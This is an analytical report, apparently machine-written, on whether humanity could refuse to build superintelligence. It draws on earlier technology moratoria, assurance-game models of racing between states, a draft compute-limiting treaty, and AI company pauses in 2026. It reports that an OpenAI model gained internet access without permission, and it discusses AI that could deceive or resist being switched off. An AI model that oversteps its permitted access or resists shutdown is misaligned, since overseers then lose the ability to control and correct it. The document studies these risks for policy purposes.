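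A 300-page technical report accompanied the warning. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, summarises its claims that mirror organisms could spread quickly worldwide, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable species to extinction. The evidence comes from theory and tests on molecules, because nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. Adamala and colleagues think scientists are at least a decade from being able to create one, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years.

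*Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists universities in Britain and Singapore among the hosts of meetings to scrutinise the findings. In February 2025 many participants in an anniversary meeting at Asilomar endorsed the call not to create mirror life, and scientists discussed it again at the Pasteur Institute in Paris that June. The same year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

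Much of the disagreement is about where the restrictions should begin. Adamala and colleagues also want to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, from which others could assemble a cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes large mirror proteins, argued in Nature in 2025 that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that fear of them should not hold back work on mirror molecules. Restricting this work too early could deprive patients of useful drugs, but if governments wait until only the last step toward a mirror organism remains, many laboratories may be able to take it.

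Mirror life is the closest parallel to artificial successors, because scientists are judging a possible competitor before it exists and might be unable to remove it once it does. A hydrogen bomb does not reproduce, and the bacteria that worried biologists at Asilomar would mostly have faced the usual immune defences and predators. Unlike an artificial successor, however, a mirror bacterium could not plan or deceive anyone.

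So far, this weighing has come closer to meeting the four conditions than the other two did. The scientists raised the question years before anyone could act on a wrong answer. Few people would dispute that mass extinction is worse than slower progress on some medicines, so a precise standard of value is hardly necessary. Foresight is incomplete, but researchers can improve it by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything alive. An equivalent test for a superintelligence is much less clear, because its goals might not show in weaker systems. Legitimacy is again the condition least well met, because scientists have led the discussion and no body has the authority to bind every country.

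### Why the outcomes may have differed

These deliberations may have ended so differently partly because the technologies differed in expected profit, how many actors could build them, how easily others could detect them, and whether safer substitutes existed.

| | Hydrogen bomb | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | None, but great military power | Large | Small | Very large, along with military power |
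| Able to build it | Two countries at first | Many laboratories, before long | Nobody yet | Perhaps a few companies and states |
| Detection | Easy once someone tests it | Difficult | Possible through purchases of special materials | Data centres are visible, but their work is not |
| Safer substitutes | Atomic bombs | Weakened bacteria | Mirror molecules that chemists make | Weaker AI, for many purposes |
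| Outcome | Built in three years | Continued under rules | Not built so far | Undecided |

Judged by these features, the hydrogen bomb should have been fairly easy to renounce. The commissioners saw no peaceful use for it, and the United States already had a substitute in the atomic bomb. Lee DuBridge, one of the advisers, calculated that about thirty atomic bombs could replace one hydrogen bomb against any realistic target. Building each hydrogen bomb would take material and reactor time that could have produced eight atomic bombs, so he expected it to be only two or three times cheaper for the area it destroyed. But American officials feared that only the Soviets would have it. Profit alone is therefore too narrow a measure of how tempting a technology is, since governments also want technologies for the power they bring, or to keep a rival from being the only one with that power.

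Companies are tempted to build superintelligence because they expect profits from it, and governments because they fear that a rival will get it first. Developers need enormous computing power, which keeps their number small for now, but better algorithms will reduce how much they need.

Large data centres are hard to hide, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether one is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. There may also be no equivalent of a test explosion to alert other countries that a treaty has been broken. Weaker AI could bring many of the benefits of superintelligence, as Aguirre argues, but it is a poor substitute if the goal is a decisive advantage over a rival, and perhaps if the goal is to live for centuries.

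Three chosen cases are weak evidence. Four features that each either favour restraint or don't can combine in 16 ways, and three cases cover at most three of them. Other cases might suggest a different pattern. For example, many countries banned the cloning of human babies after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists, although many laboratories might have tried and a secret attempt would be hard to detect.

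It is also too early to tell whether the warning about mirror life worked, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium by now anyway. Galison and Bernstein describe December 1949 as the high point of opposition to the hydrogen bomb, when plans for it seemed doomed on every front, but Truman approved it the following month.

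## Whether a decision not to build could hold

Truman could have stopped the American hydrogen bomb most easily in 1949, when nobody knew whether it would work. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change or abandon it, but they don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

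Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, when they could have chosen another additive at little cost. By the 1970s researchers had strong evidence that the lead harmed children, but most of the world's cars and refineries relied on it. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021.

A successor would make the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma much worse. People eventually got rid of leaded petrol, but a superior successor could stop people from removing it. Collingridge advised choosing technologies people could still correct later. By that standard, they could keep building AI systems they can switch off, but they would have to recognise the first system they couldn't switch off before they built it.

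AI developers and their critics disagree about when to slow down. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

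Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worry more about losing the ability to stop. With each year that a halt is delayed, more AI chips spread around the world, where inspectors would have trouble finding them, and governments have more time to build secret facilities. Both concerns are reasonable. Together they suggest stopping when models are just capable enough to learn from, but nobody has a reliable way to recognise that moment.

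### The claim that rivals will build it anyway

Many people who accept the danger still think refusing to build superintelligence is pointless because someone else will. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has given roughly this reason for taking part. Developers make a similar argument about countries. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* holds that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that lead can shape the rules. If everyone reasons this way, they will all build superintelligence, partly because each believed someone else would.

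A simple game shows when a state would have good reason to believe it. Suppose two states can each build superintelligence or hold back, and each gets 0 if neither builds. A state that builds alone and keeps control gains 100, while its rival loses 50 by becoming the weaker power. If both build and keep control, each has an even chance of coming first, so each gains 25 on average. If either state loses control, both lose 1,000.

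Let *p* be the chance of losing control. Against a rival that holds back, building is worth

(1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 1,000.

This is negative once *p* is above 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent. Above that level, even a selfish state should hold back if its rival does. The threshold depends on how bad the state thinks losing control would be. A ruler who counted it as a loss of only 200 would build at any risk below 33 per cent.

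A state that holds back is still exposed to the danger if its rival builds. Suppose that *p* is 15 per cent if one state builds and 18 per cent if both do, because racing makes them less careful. The table shows what each choice is worth to a state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0.85 × (−50) − 0.15 × 1,000 = −192.5 |
| Build | 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −65 | 0.82 × 25 − 0.18 × 1,000 = −159.5 |

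Each state does best to build if the other builds and to hold back if it doesn't. Restraint and racing are therefore both stable, since neither state gains by changing course alone, although both would be much better off if they stopped racing together. Which outcome occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

A state can have good reason to hold back without being certain that its rival will. In this example, a state that holds back does worse by 33 than if it had built when its rival builds, and better by 65 when its rival also holds back. It should therefore hold back if it thinks the rival is at least 34 per cent likely to do the same. The next table repeats the calculation at other levels of risk, always adding three percentage points if both states build.

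| Chance of losing control if one state builds | What building alone is worth | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | Building pays whatever the rival does |
| 10% | −10 | 79% |
| 15% | −65 | 34% |
| 20% | −120 | 20% |

If the risk is 10 per cent, inspections that raised each state's confidence in the other from 60 to 80 per cent would be enough to make both hold back instead of racing. At 20 per cent, the states would need much less reassurance. Better evidence of danger can therefore partly replace inspections.

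The table also shows how the less worried government can decide for both. If one government puts the risk at 5 per cent, it will build. The other then does better by building too, even if it puts the risk at 15 per cent. The AI researchers that AI Impacts surveyed disagreed by more than these two governments do.

### A model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in May with a more detailed model. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure they derive from expert surveys. They vary how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain it is who would win.

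Depending on these numbers, the states end up in one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, each would rather pause if the other does, as in the example above. In Subversion, the leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the one behind races because cutting corners gives it a chance to overtake.

In the model, the harm from losing control is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for two equally capable states.

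| Contest | Cost at which a joint pause becomes stable | Cost at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.6 times a safe win | 8.9 times |
| Winner takes everything, higher uncertainty | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller, low uncertainty | 0.8 times | 5.9 times |

A pause is more attractive when states are less sure that racing would bring victory, because they expect to gain less from racing. It is also more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller, because coming second is less frightening. Governments might therefore make a pause more stable by promising to share the benefits of any superintelligence with the country that comes second, if they could make the promise credible.

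The last column is more optimistic than the simple game. With a loss ten times as large as the gain, a state in the simple game still raced if its rival did, whereas two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model would pause. The results differ because a pausing state in their model concentrates on safety but can still win, and its superintelligence is then completely safe. In the first row of the table, a pausing state beats a racing rival 18 per cent of the time.

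Pausing in this sense is closer to building carefully than to deciding not to build. If the pausing state had no chance of winning, it would face the same 15 per cent danger whether it paused or raced against a racing rival, so no amount of harm from a disaster would be enough to make it pause. The model's result for a joint pause is therefore more relevant to a moratorium than its result for pausing alone.

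Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments have become more afraid of losing control. More than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That October, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. In November, 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration about catastrophic risks. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

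These events show that politicians were paying attention but are weak evidence that a moratorium is near. No leading developer paused for six months in response to the letter, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. As Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, the model also treats each state as a single rational actor, although a president facing an election may care more about the next few years than about the country's long-term survival. The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

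### How an agreement would work

States in an assurance game need evidence that their rivals are holding back. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, drafted a treaty to provide it. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that almost every other country would eventually join. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

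The treaty would restrict how many arithmetic operations developers may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | No restriction |

People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train another one like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 whose training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

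Inspectors could check compliance because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few factories can make. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

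Sixteen H100s working at half their maximum speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate they would take two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A small hidden cluster therefore seems fairly harmless now, but it would become more dangerous as developers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by two-thirds every year. After five years of such progress, the same 16 chips could train, in about six days, a model as capable as one that takes them four years now.

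The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI models more capable or would help people evade the monitoring. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they believe inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers without this ban. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for inspectors to interview.

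If a country outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls, and could then take stronger measures to disrupt the project. The restrictions would last until researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and experts agreed that their methods worked, which might take decades.

*Keep the Future Human* claims that limits on AI would need less international cooperation than people might think. This is plausible for the first few years, since few companies and countries can now train the leading models. It becomes less plausible as the methods improve and more countries acquire enough chips.

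### What an agreement would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, would hurt industry and investors, and could expose secrets to inspectors. They also admit that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign it. They propose starting with small steps that make AI projects more transparent and build trust.

No one could easily enforce the treaty against the United States or China. Sanctions might stop a small country, but an attack on a data centre in either of these two could start a nuclear war. Both would keep their chips, so either could abandon the treaty and quickly resume large training runs. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down the existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using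 today's AI. Their choice makes the treaty easier to join, but it gives each country more reason to fear that the other will suddenly abandon it.

Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close, but if it is still many decades away, governments would hold these powers for most of that time without preventing anything. The council overseeing the restrictions would begin with only the United States and China as members, so most of humanity would have no vote on how long they lasted.

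The treaty would delay any help superintelligence might give people who are now ill or old. At today's death rate, some 620 million people would die during a ten-year halt, though nobody knows how many of them a superintelligence could have saved. The treaty would still allow specialised AI systems, such as self-driving cars, and some medical research could use such systems. Scher and colleagues accept the remaining loss because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, a judgement Bostrom disputes with his calculations.

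The draft's focus on controlling training may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues warn that controlling training will not be enough once existing models can do a large part of AI research. Inspectors would then also have to control what people do with those models. METR found in November that AI was responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this point is close.

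### The pauses and promises of 2026

Competition weakened one company's commitments. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the simple game, a company that expects its rivals to keep going would also choose not to pause.

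In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask their employers to stop in the meantime.

Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after one of them gained internet access without permission. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns.

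Amodei's September essay proposed that all developers slow down together. He wanted each leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI later did the same. Both the essay and its sequel rule out a complete halt.

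Governments have done less. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on safety practices. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The United States and China also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The American treasury secretary said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which would seem to rule out a treaty like Scher and colleagues'.

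On 30 November, Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. After training a model more advanced than any before, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to develop later ones. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

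In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would make every leading developer slow down. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* describes proposals to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train future ones, and to let the government halt dangerous projects. Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states might get ahead, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely.

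Only the first of these reasons depends on rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would not, an agreement with China could not persuade him to stop, however well inspectors enforced it. Mowshowitz also writes that the evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised.

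A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. If the limits stayed low, nobody would build a superior successor. But OpenAI wants to adjust them as confidence in safety methods improves, so the proposal could lead to superintelligence in stages.

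### What changed in the companies' work

OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's November delay directly interrupted the development of new models. OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it halted the rollout, so that decision mainly limited customers' access to an existing model. No company has announced that it cancelled a model because of the employees' statement, the White House accord or the talks with China. These efforts could still make a later agreement easier, particularly if outside evaluators can assure companies that their rivals are keeping their promises.

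Anthropic's delay is also only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. But dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. Their move could have a more lasting effect than the six-week delay.

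A six-week pause makes little difference to the overall pace if METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. At that speed, a company that paused for six weeks every year would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. To return to its old pace, it would have to pause for half of each year.

Even so, the delays count against the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, yet two of them delayed for several weeks without knowing whether the others would follow. Investors did not punish Anthropic, whose shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the delay, although they had fallen the week before. A company would find it much harder to stop for six months, because it could lose its lead. Both companies also stopped in order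 to continue more safely, so neither has tested whether a decision not to build superintelligence would last.

A law could bind all American developers at once. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in November's midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a ban on superintelligence. Such a law would remove the pressure American companies put on one another, but not the pressure from China. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a ban in the United States alone would give both governments about that long to reach an agreement.
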